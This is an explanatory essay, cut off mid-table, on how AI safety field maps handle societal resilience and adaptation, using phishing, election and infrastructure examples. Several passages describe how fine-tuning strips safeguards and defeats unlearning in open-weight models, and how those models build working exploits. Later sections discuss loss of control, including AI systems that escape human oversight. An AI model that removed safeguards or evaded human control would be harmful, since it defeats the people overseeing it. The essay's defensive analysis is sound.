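# Societal resilience and adaptation in maps of AI safety research

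## What AI safety maps show and where they usually stop

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It has become a large field, and several researchers and organisations publish field maps, which classify the research to help people find their way around and spot neglected areas. Most maps sort the research by what a developer does to an AI model before and after releasing it.

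Some frameworks add an outer layer, under names such as societal resilience and societal adaptation. Work in this layer changes society rather than the model, so that the same AI capability does less harm. Examples include better spam filters and schemes that compensate fraud victims. People who map AI safety research disagree about whether to include such work, and their choice affects which areas look neglected.

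### Who uses a field map

Newcomers are the obvious readers of AI safety maps. Arb Research, a group that reviews technical AI safety every year, arranged about 800 links by research agenda in its third review, partly to help new researchers see their options. The review often explains the reasoning behind an agenda and names people who work on it.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for that review. To divide money between kinds of work, funders have to be able to name them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues that clear categories help funding agencies and foundations aim their money at particular risks. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research into AI reliability and security, also ranks the categories. Experts rated each research area for importance and for tractability (roughly, how feasible progress is), and the product of the two ratings gave the area's "promise". Because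 the survey asked about results within two years, slower research scored worse. The survey lists important but difficult areas separately, for funders with large budgets or a willingness to make long bets. An area left off the questionnaire has no score, even if nobody judged it unimportant.

Governments also read maps of AI safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts policy options without recommending any, and an official looking for something to fund or require will probably start from its headings.

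Maps of AI safety research also reflect what their makers know and choose to cover. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* warns that it probably leans towards the areas its author knows best. Arb Research states, "We don't cover security or resilience at all." Limiting the scope this way is a reasonable way to keep a huge job manageable, but readers who skip the scope note may assume that no work exists on the omitted topics.

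### Stages, layers and kinds of harm

AI safety maps commonly follow the life of a product. They begin with risk assessment, such as testing whether a model can help someone write malicious software. The next stage is building the model, which includes choosing training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. After release, the company monitors for abuse and fixes the problems it finds. Bengio and colleagues define the "AI lifecycle" as running from data collection to monitoring and updates after deployment.

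In all of these stages, the developer or the deployer (the organisation that uses the model in a product or service) takes the action. Outside auditors contribute to risk assessment, but they often depend on the developer for access, and the developer usually decides what to change in response to their findings.

One can also sort safety work by where it intervenes on the path from building an AI system to someone being harmed by it. Each point on that path where someone can act is a layer of intervention. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one layer, and a spam filter is another. A map organized around the product ends at the developer's last layer, even though others may still be able to act before the harm occurs.

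Some AI harms come from misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Others are accidents, in which nobody intends the harm and the system fails to work as its developer or user meant it to, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Bengio and colleagues call this a malfunction. They also count loss of control as a malfunction, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control deserves its own name because switching the system off, the ordinary response to an accident, may no longer be possible.

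These distinctions partly determine what a map contains. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* reserves "safety" for unintentional harm and puts deliberate misuse under "security". Anyone who adopts that usage will leave a lot of the outer layer off a safety map before considering which layers to cover, because much of that layer deals with criminals.

### One phishing email, from training to loss

A phishing email is designed to look like it comes from someone trustworthy so that the recipient will click a link, give up a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. AI models write such emails well, and phishing is a convenient example to follow because many different people have a chance to interfere.

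During training, when only the developer can act, the developer could try to teach the model to refuse requests for phishing emails. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why this has limited effect. The text of a phishing email is ordinary. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment or follow a link, but the malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked webpage, which the model never receives. The model therefore couldn't refuse every request for a phishing email without refusing to write emails altogether.

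The title of their essay is broader than this example supports, and they allow exceptions themselves, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures make sense for the model and others for the system or the setting in which people use it. For phishing, at least, the two positions may be compatible. A model can refuse an openly criminal request, but nothing in a request for a friendly reminder about Thursday's deadline shows that the message is meant for phishing.

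Next the developer releases the model, and how it does so determines who can act afterwards. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can review an account's past requests and suspend the account. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is much easier than building safety into the model, because a pattern of hundreds of requests reveals more than any single one. If the model is open-weight, its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, are public, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Bengio and colleagues explain that the developer cannot recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that much of its use happens where no developer is monitoring it. In February 2026 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests.

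A lag of that size gives no protection against phishing, because much older models were already good enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help, and 56% for emails by the AI with a person assisting. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the small differences mean nothing. The scam email was also much less personal than the others, which probably explains part of the gap. But the AI matched the experts using 2024 models, and open-weight models have since passed that general level, so refusals and suspended accounts at one company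 cannot keep the ability from a determined scammer.

Police and prosecutors may deter some people from writing scam emails. Once a scammer has written one, the recipient's email provider can scan it and check its links against a list of known bad addresses. AI can help defenders as well as scammers. When Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, it caught 97.25% of them and raised no false alarms. The false-alarm result is weaker evidence, since the test included only 18 legitimate emails. No office would accept a filter that wrongly blocked one real email in twenty, yet such a filter would let all 18 through about 40% of the time.

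If the email arrives, the recipient decides whether to click. Employers can train staff to be suspicious. They can also limit the harm a click does, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in.

The FBI has warned that chat programs can quickly produce official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, some with instructions to wire funds (CU Times, *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, 2026). The finance department can require a second person to approve the payment, and the bank can hold an unusual transfer. If the money is lost anyway, the bank may recover some of it, the police may find the thief, and an insurer or a compensation scheme may repay the victim.

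Americans reported 22,364 cases of AI-related fraud to the FBI for 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. That is about 4% of the year's total losses of $20.877 billion (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026). It is hard to know how much of the AI-related fraud was phishing, because the figure includes fake audio and video as well as emails (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*). The true number could be much higher, because the count depends on victims realising that AI was involved, and a well-written email offers few clues about who or what wrote it.

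After the scammer has the email, nearly everyone who can act is outside the AI industry: the email provider, the employer, the recipient, the bank, the insurer, the police. Most of what they do works the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives general reasons for such measures, which it places on a five-step path from an AI system to its harmful effects. Advanced models are getting cheaper to develop, so there are more developers to keep track of. Safeguards on models fail, or people remove them. And the same capability often serves good and bad purposes, so it is hard to restrict the bad uses without restricting the good ones.

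### Defence in depth and the outermost layer

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. People can't stop every phishing email, for example, but they don't have to if other safeguards can prevent the harm. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain this with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. Nuclear plant operators apply the same principle by running the plant as reliably as they can, monitoring it for faults, and still preparing for an emergency.

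A layer of defence can help without stopping an attacker. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, distinguishes defences that block attackers from defences meant to delay them until someone notices. A bank's hold on a large transfer is the second kind. It doesn't block the email, but it gives the real chief executive a few hours to say that she never asked for the money.

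All of this depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. Dung and Mai point out that extra layers add no protection if every layer fails under the same conditions. Refusal training and account monitoring come close to this, because a scammer can get around both by switching to an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. The spam filter would still be in place, which is an advantage of the outer layer, but that layer also has weak points. An employee who trusts a confirming phone call from the boss is less safe now that criminals can fake voices.

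This layer is outermost in two senses: it is furthest from the model, and it comes last on the causal path, close to the loss. The two usually go together, but not always. Fear of prosecution, for example, works far from any model but takes effect before the scammer writes anything. Being outermost doesn't make the layer less important, and it may be most of the protection anyone has against an altered open-weight model. Narayanan and Kapoor want more of these defences, but concede that they place a great burden on the rest of society while the developers collect the profits.

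One question is whether the layer belongs on a map of technical AI safety research, since banks, email providers and police do so much of the work, and much of it would be worth doing even if nobody had ever built a language model. The other is how including the layer affects judgments about coverage gaps, the parts of a map with too little work in them by some stated standard. A funder whose map ends at the developer's last safeguard may think that nobody is working beyond it, while a funder who counts all of email filtering, which is decades old, as AI safety may think that the area needs no more money.

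## Societal adaptation: avoidance, defence and remedy

Deciding whether the outer layer belongs on a map of AI safety requires a rule for what the layer includes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2025) offers one. The paper is also the source of the five-step path in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, where Jamie Bernardi explains the same ideas less formally.

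"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Capability-modifying interventions change which capabilities companies develop or who can access them. Training a model to refuse requests and suspending a scammer's account are both capability-modifying. A spam filter is adaptation because it changes neither the model nor the scammer's access to it.

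The "holding fixed" clause sets up a comparison and doesn't mean that capabilities will stand still. For example, phishing losses might fall by half in a year when banks start delaying large transfers and a leading developer withdraws a model that scammers liked. Only the fall that would have happened with the model still available counts as adaptation. Loss figures from before and after can't separate the two effects, so measuring adaptation requires an estimate of how far losses would have fallen without the withdrawal.

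Earlier writers called a very similar idea "defence", thinking mainly of deliberate misuse. Bernardi and colleagues also include accidents and loss of control, and use "defence" for only one part of adaptation.

Bernardi and colleagues compare their distinction to one in climate policy. Climate mitigation cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to reduce warming, while climate adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still happens, for example with flood defences or different crops. Just as flood defences don't justify burning more coal, Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation in addition to work on capabilities. Their main worry about the paper is that people will read it as a call to do less work on capabilities. The comparison fails in one important way, because a scammer who meets a good spam filter will try something else, whereas the sea doesn't change tactics in response to flood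 defences.

Bernardi's essay adds road safety as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The essay credits speed limits, awareness campaigns, changing attitudes to drink-driving, seat belts, airbags and crumple zones. This is good evidence that people can learn to live with a dangerous machine, but weaker evidence for adaptation in particular, because crumple zones are part of the car and so resemble changes an AI developer makes to a model.

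### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps and look for what someone could do just before each one. In their running example, a criminal uses spear phishing to get into an arms manufacturer's computers and sells the information on them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses.

| Step | In the example | What someone can do just before it | Kind of measure |
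|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write the emails | Leave the capability out, or train the model to refuse | Capability-modifying |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the rules | Capability-modifying |
| Use | The criminal sends emails that the model wrote | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; threaten punishment | Avoidance |
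| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the files | Train staff, warn them about suspicious emails, limit who can open sensitive files | Defence |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and uses them | Plant false documents among the real ones; discourage knowledgeable staff from working for that state | Remedy |

The three kinds of adaptation are avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance reduces harmful use. Defence reduces the initial harm when harmful use does occur, and remedy reduces the later impact of that harm.

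One can make a harmful use harder, by keeping something the attacker needs out of reach, or make it less attractive than the alternatives. Military strategists call these deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Harmful use also includes honest use with a worrying chance of going wrong. Bernardi and colleagues concede that "operation" might be a better word than "use", since an AI system outside anyone's control may have no user.

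An "initial harm" is roughly an event that would, by default, leave someone worse off or violate a right. The definition says "by default" because a remedy might make up for the whole loss, or more. If a worker loses a job to AI and receives compensation worth more than the old salary, the initial harm still happened, but the worker ends up financially better off.

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that almost any real case can be divided into these steps in several ways. They advise first choosing the use, harm or impact of interest, then working out the other steps from there. This choice can change which category a measure belongs to. For example, a rule that a second person must approve large payments is a remedy if the initial harm is the theft of a password, because it limits what the thief can do next. If the initial harm is the loss of the money, the same rule is a defence. So a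 count of the work on remedies means little unless the person counting specifies which harm is treated as the initial one.

### The phishing case in numbers

The chain gives a rough way to work out what adaptation is worth:

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × loss per success

Avoidance lowers the number of attacks, defence lowers the share that succeed, and remedy lowers the loss from each successful attack. The numbers below are invented and describe one company over one year.

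| | Attacks | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20 | 0.3 | $1 million | $6 million |
| Avoidance only | 15 | 0.3 | $1 million | $4.5 million |
| Defence only | 20 | 0.2 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Remedy only | 20 | 0.3 | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| All three | 15 | 0.2 | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |

Three moderate improvements together save $4.5 million, three quarters of the expected loss. Their separate savings of $1.5 million, $2 million and $3 million add up to $6.5 million, which is more than the company's entire expected loss. The measures overlap because avoiding an attack removes the need to block it, and blocking it leaves no stolen money to recover. A funder who evaluates each measure separately and adds up the savings will overestimate their combined effect.

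The multiplication also leaves out how attackers react. Suppose the five missing attacks went to another company that has done nothing to protect itself. At the old success rate and the old loss, they cost that company $1.5 million. The first company's loss has still fallen to $1.5 million, but society loses $3 million in total, so a third of the apparent saving was a loss moved to the other company. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this when they describe avoidance as making harmful use costlier "compared to relevant alternatives", which for a scammer include attacking another company.

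Attackers can also make up for a lower success rate by launching more attacks. At a success rate of 0.3, they need twenty attacks to get six successes, and at 0.2 they need thirty. The ten extra attacks were expensive when each email took an hour of a skilled person's time, but they cost very little when an AI model writes the emails.

The attackers who give up are probably not typical either. If a new law deters five amateurs whose attacks worked only a tenth of the time, the fifteen professionals who remain succeed about 37% of the time. Avoidance then saves $0.5 million instead of $1.5 million.

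For remedies, the loss per success depends on whose loss is counted. Insurance can halve the victim's loss without reducing what the thief takes, because everyone who pays premiums covers the difference. Spreading a loss can be well worth doing, since a company may survive a bad year with insurance and fail without it, but it doesn't recover the stolen money. None of the figures include the cost of running the measures.

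### Falling costs and the control of capabilities

Bernardi and colleagues give three arguments for putting more effort into adaptation, one of which is that training keeps getting cheaper. Training a model to a given standard takes less and less compute (processing power), and compute itself gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to do it. Eventually there are too many for a government to oversee, and society has to adapt to what these models can do. Some of the developers may also be private individuals, whom few people would want a government to oversee.

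Their evidence was already strong in 2024. Training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

Later figures support this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tracked the least compute needed for a model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, after correcting for lucky guesses. This minimum fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of how much the compute needed for a given level of capability falls each year, which range from 3-fold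 to 60-fold. A capability that takes $100 million of compute today would cost about $1.2 million in four years at the slowest rate, or less than $30,000 in two years at the fastest.

One objection is that 15% is a low bar, and the most dangerous capabilities may be the newest ones. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the scale of training, and the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period they studied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the gain in efficiency to methods that help mainly at large scale. Developers who kept scaling up saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while small developers saw progress much closer to that of the hardware. A government might then keep control of the frontier by watching a few rich companies.

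One reply, suggested in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that with a fixed amount of compute they might find better methods for small training runs. Another comes from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which compares a developer on a constant $1,000 budget with companies whose spending grows exponentially. The gap in training loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors) first widens and later shrinks, because extra compute brings less and less improvement. This result is theoretical, however, and a small gap in prediction errors could still mean a large gap in what the systems can do.

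Some dangers come from reaching a fixed level of ability, and others from being ahead of everyone else. Phishing needs only a fixed level, and the cost of reaching it has fallen far. Breaking into well-maintained software depends more on being ahead, because the defenders' tools improve too. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on the relative frontier may stay feasible for longer than controls on an absolute level, but they still want adaptation alongside them.

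Open-weight models have changed this argument more than the figures on training costs have, because nobody has to train a model that someone else gives away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested leading open-weight models on cyberattack skills and found them level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. They can also be cheap to run. In Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped.

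The practical conclusion still holds, but the original argument for it, that there would be too many developers to control, does not. A fairly small number of well-funded companies release the leading open-weight models, and governments know who they are. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, the organisation's chief technology officer, writes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would have left them available elsewhere. Control at the point of release is therefore more a political problem than a technical one, at least for now. After release, the problem is technical again because nobody can recall the copies.

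### What removes a safeguard

Bernardi and colleagues also argue that some harmful use will get past the safeguards on models, so people need protection that works when those safeguards fail. A safeguard protects people only if the developer installs it, nobody removes or gets around it, and the model doesn't leak. Each of these conditions sometimes fails. The French company Mistral released some models without safeguards, to let users test their own moderation. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

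Evidence since then mostly supports them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fine-tuning (training a finished model further) on fewer than 100 examples reversed protective techniques in open-weight models. Some developers release models with even weaker safeguards. When the British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

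Unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is a weaker safeguard than Bernardi and colleagues suggested when they described it as harder to undo than most. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite later work that defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples, which showed that the methods had only hidden the knowledge. More robust methods exist, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

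Closed models have some of the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the open-weight Llama 2 and also from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune because OpenAI sold that as a service. It concludes that restricting open weights misses the real target. That seems too strong, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and refuse a customer, while nobody can do that when people fine-tune a model on their own computers.

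The best objection to the argument is that developers can apply safeguards before training. If they remove hazardous material from the training data, the model never learns it, so users can't reactivate it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences now available. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering is limited because a user can give the model the missing information, for example through a search tool, and because researchers don't yet know in general which training texts produce which capabilities. It may work well for the details of making a pathogen, but it can't do much about phishing, which relies on the same skill as writing a normal email.

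Adaptation sometimes fails too, as Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge. So a case for adaptation has to show more than the weakness of safeguards. It also has to show that a particular adaptive measure works in the situations where safeguards fail, and their paper doesn't try to show this for any of its examples.

### Restrictions that also stop good uses

The remaining argument is that adaptation can preserve more of a model's benefits. A restriction on the model usually takes effect before anyone knows what a user wants the capability for, so it blocks good and bad uses alike. Adaptation can target a particular use or harm without restricting everyone else. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, removing knowledge of virology from a model may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists who are trying to fight disease. Open release likewise helps innovation and lets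 outsiders examine a model, but it has also helped people make sexual images of others without their consent.

The benefits lost to a restriction depend on which capability it covers. Krikorian's introduction to the Mozilla report describes broadcasters in New Zealand who build speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone. A rule against releasing the most capable open models would barely affect these benefits. Tse and colleagues limit their own proposals to open-weight models near the frontier, partly for this reason. A developer can also restrict a risky capability selectively, by giving it only to researchers it has vetted.

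Adaptation also has side effects. Requiring proof of humanity on social media makes life harder for people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and holding large transfers delays honest payments as well as fraudulent ones. Which approach has worse side effects should be checked case by case.

The trade-off is sharpest where attackers and defenders need exactly the same skill, such as finding flaws in software. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had been released with open weights. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and little had visibly changed a month after its release. An early test of this view came in autumn 2026 with "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*,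 Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains its software.

Lambert points out that in the Firefox attacks, an attacker who has found a flaw still has to set up a website that exploits it and get people to visit. This fits the causal chain well, since each of those steps gives somebody a chance to interfere. However, his evidence covers only a few weeks, and the absence of visible disaster is hard to interpret when, by his best guess, more people and resources are going into patching software.

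The argument from benefits is also conditional, because adaptation lets people benefit safely from a dangerous capability only to the extent that they have adapted. A developer who releases a model because society could in principle defend itself is relying on defences that may not yet exist. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation shouldn't give developers free rein to take risks.

### Elections, infrastructure and AI decision-makers

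The paper applies the categories to three risks to show that the framework helps people think of measures. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how likely the risks are or how good the suggested measures would be.

Someone could manipulate an election by using AI to make fake recordings of politicians or to target false stories at individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe things they otherwise wouldn't. The impact is a result that doesn't reflect what voters want, or a general loss of trust, which also lets politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. For avoidance, governments could make election interference a crime, and platforms could ask for proof that an account belongs to a human. Defences include public awareness campaigns, records of where a photograph came from, and tools that detect AI-generated content. Remedies tend to be general rather than specific to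 AI. As a last resort, a government can rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for reasons unrelated to AI.

In the cyberterrorism case, small groups use AI to attack power grids, hospitals or communications. State hackers have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without AI. The worry is that AI could let many more people do it, including some who don't fear retaliation. Countries could agree to track and prosecute attackers together. Defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and could share information about attacks in progress. The remedies are mostly conventional engineering, such as backup power for hospitals, spare capacity and drills for restarting the grid.

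Unlike the other cases, loss of control to AI decision-makers can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies, governments and armies hand over decisions because the AI system seems cheaper or better than the people it replaces. The initial harm occurs when AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The impact could be biased or reckless decisions, people losing the skills to decide for themselves or, in the extreme, an existential catastrophe.

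Here avoidance means keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale. Defence includes requiring a human to sign off on some decisions, as a 2023 US Senate bill would have done for nuclear launches. Auditors could also check high-stakes decisions before anyone acts on them, and the law could protect whistleblowers. As a remedy, a government agency could "bust" a harmful AI decision-maker in a critical role, much like antitrust agencies act against companies.

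That remedy works only while the agency still has the power to carry it out. A hospital can start its generator without the hackers' cooperation, but an agency can't remove an AI system that has already escaped human control. The framework therefore covers the slow version of this risk better than the fast one, for which society must rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

### The adaptation cycle

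Lists of measures go out of date, so Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step process. Society first identifies and assesses the risks from advanced AI, then identifies and compares possible responses. Finally, it puts the best ones into practice and measures how well they work, which leads back to assessing the remaining risk. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this process. Many other authors use the word more broadly, to cover withstanding and recovering from a shock.

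Assessing a risk requires information from several points along the causal chain. Reports of large training runs show where new capabilities will probably appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, usage statistics show who is relying on it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Early warning is especially valuable because it gives people time to prepare. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure in anticipation of attacks using AI that finds software flaws.

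Most of this information comes from developers or from people they let in. Adaptation happens outside the AI industry, but its first step depends on the industry. In 2024 the UK's institute still lacked pre-release access to some leading models, which Bernardi and colleagues cite as an example of poor international coordination. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone can download them, but testers who rely on the download get access no earlier than the public does.

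Researchers can compare responses using models, controlled trials or natural experiments, and should count the effect on beneficial uses as well as the cost. Sometimes the right response has yet to be invented. Carrying it out may be the hardest part. After people understood the dangers of smoking, governments took decades to act. A response needs people who understand the problem, institutions with money and staff, and often cooperation between countries.

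Researchers disagree about whether society has decades to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues think the pace of AI makes the cycle unusually difficult, and that some harms, such as unrest after mass job losses, could become hard to reverse if the response comes late. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a new capability spreads through the economy only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, which took decades for electricity. They too favour resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. But their evidence is about legitimate users, such as hospitals, which have safety rules to follow and a lot to lose. Criminal gangs don't have these constraints, so defenders may well adopt AI more slowly than attackers, which would be a reason for concern.

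### Measures that are hard to place

Some of the paper's own examples are hard to categorise, and punishment is the easiest of these to place. Bernardi and colleagues count sentencing a scammer as avoidance, even though it happens after the harm is done, because the threat of a sentence deters other scammers. They classify measures by where on the chain they take effect, regardless of when they happen. By the same logic, a company that suspends a scammer's account is acting on diffusion, even though the scammer has already used the model. A measure can also belong to two categories, as when a court's sentence includes an order to repay the victim and so is a remedy as well as avoidance.

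Staged release is harder to classify. A developer who gives a new model to a few users first and to everyone later is changing who has access to it, which the paper lists under diffusion. But the paper also includes staged release among its nine recommendations for adaptation, on the grounds that it gives society more time to adapt. Z.AI, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company opened wider access through its own servers, and finally it published the weights.

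Staged release isn't adaptation under this definition, because it doesn't hold diffusion fixed. A sensible plan for adaptation may still include it without contradiction, because it makes adaptation easier by giving people more time. How much that helps depends on what people do with the time. If banks and software companies spend the extra months as they would have anyway, staged release postpones the harm without reducing it. A map would place staged release under adaptation if it sorted projects by their purpose, but not if it sorted them by what they change.

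Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people want them to, is the hardest to place. Bernardi and colleagues suggest, as a defence against loss of control, investing heavily in ensuring that AI systems act "in accordance with our wishes", even where humans can't supervise them effectively. Most maps of AI safety would put that work at the centre, far from the outer layer. Elsewhere in the paper, Bernardi and colleagues class making a model more likely to refuse harmful requests as a development intervention, which is on the capability-modifying side.

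If "capabilities" means only what a system can do, not what it tends to do, then alignment might leave capabilities fixed and so count as adaptation, because it mostly changes tendencies. Refusal training also changes tendencies, so it would count as adaptation too, along with much of what developers call safety work.

It makes more sense to split the suggestion in two. Methods for checking the decisions of an AI system already in use leave the system unchanged, so they fit under defence. The work that Bernardi and colleagues cite at this point is partly of this kind, since it concerns how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Training a system to have different aims belongs under development because it produces a different system. The same research group may well do both, sometimes in one project that uses the results of the checks to retrain the model.

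## Societal resilience: meanings, measurement and evidence

Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt, but in everyday speech the word more often means recovery, as when a town gets back to normal after a flood. Writers on AI safety use both meanings and several others, so two funders who support "resilience" may be paying for quite different work.

### Four meanings of the word

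People use "resilience" to mean returning to an earlier state after harm, continuing to function during it, becoming less vulnerable to it, or being able to adapt. Suppose criminals attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The hospital's technicians restore its records from a copy. Meanwhile, nurses keep the wards running with paper charts. Afterwards the hospital splits its network into separate parts so that the next intruder can't move freely between them. It might also hire people to watch for new kinds of attack and give them the authority to change its systems again.

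Engineers also use the word in several senses. *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) sorts its technical uses into four groups: rebounding from a shock, robustness, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits, and a network design that sustains the ability to adapt to future surprises. These don't exactly match the four in the hospital example. Using paper charts counts as robustness if the hospital planned for it, but is closer to stretching if the nurses improvised.

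These meanings of resilience can conflict. Restoring the old system quickly may restore the flaw that let the criminals in, and keeping every ward online during the attack may let the infection spread. After job losses, it may be impossible to return to the earlier state. Bengio and colleagues list unemployment insurance as a way to absorb the shock of automation, and it helps support a household while someone looks for work. But if AI now does that kind of work everywhere, the person needs a different occupation.

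In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), the ecologist C. S. Holling described a less obvious conflict, in which improving a system's engineering resilience can weaken its ecological resilience. Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists a disturbance and how fast it returns to normal. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system.

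One of his examples is African grassland. Wild herds used to graze it heavily from time to time, which gave an advantage to deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Ranchers instead keep a steady, moderate number of cattle, which favours grasses that grow faster but die in a drought. The land produces more until a drought comes and shrubs take over. In eastern Canada, spraying insecticide against the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s protected the paper industry in the short term. The industry then built more mills, which depended on a forest that had become more vulnerable to a severe outbreak.

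Something similar could happen with phishing. If a filter blocks nearly every malicious email, employees get little practice at spotting the few that get through. But Holling also gives a reason not to take this argument too far. Cold-blooded land animals can survive body temperatures across a range of about 40°C. Birds and mammals, which regulate their temperature closely, can survive a range of only about 20°C, yet they flourished despite this loss of tolerance. A good filter may likewise be worth having even if it makes staff less alert, as long as the employer realises how much now depends on it.

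Countries face such trade-offs too. *No Place to Hide* reviews which regions would best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. Isolation and self-sufficiency in food often help, but even Australia, which was resilient in the widest range of scenarios, would need trade and international cooperation. Measures that help with the immediate impact can also conflict with those that help in the long run.

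### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bengio and colleagues combine most of these meanings in one scheme. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, and recovery restores normal functions afterwards. Adaptation changes society so that it is less vulnerable to later shocks. This is a narrower meaning of "adaptation" than that of Bernardi and colleagues, who use the word for the whole outer layer.

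The table gives one of their examples for each function and two kinds of risk.

| Function | Biological attack | Synthetic media (fake images, audio and video) |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Teach people to judge media critically |
| Absorb | Detect outbreaks early | Detect and label fakes while the platform keeps running |
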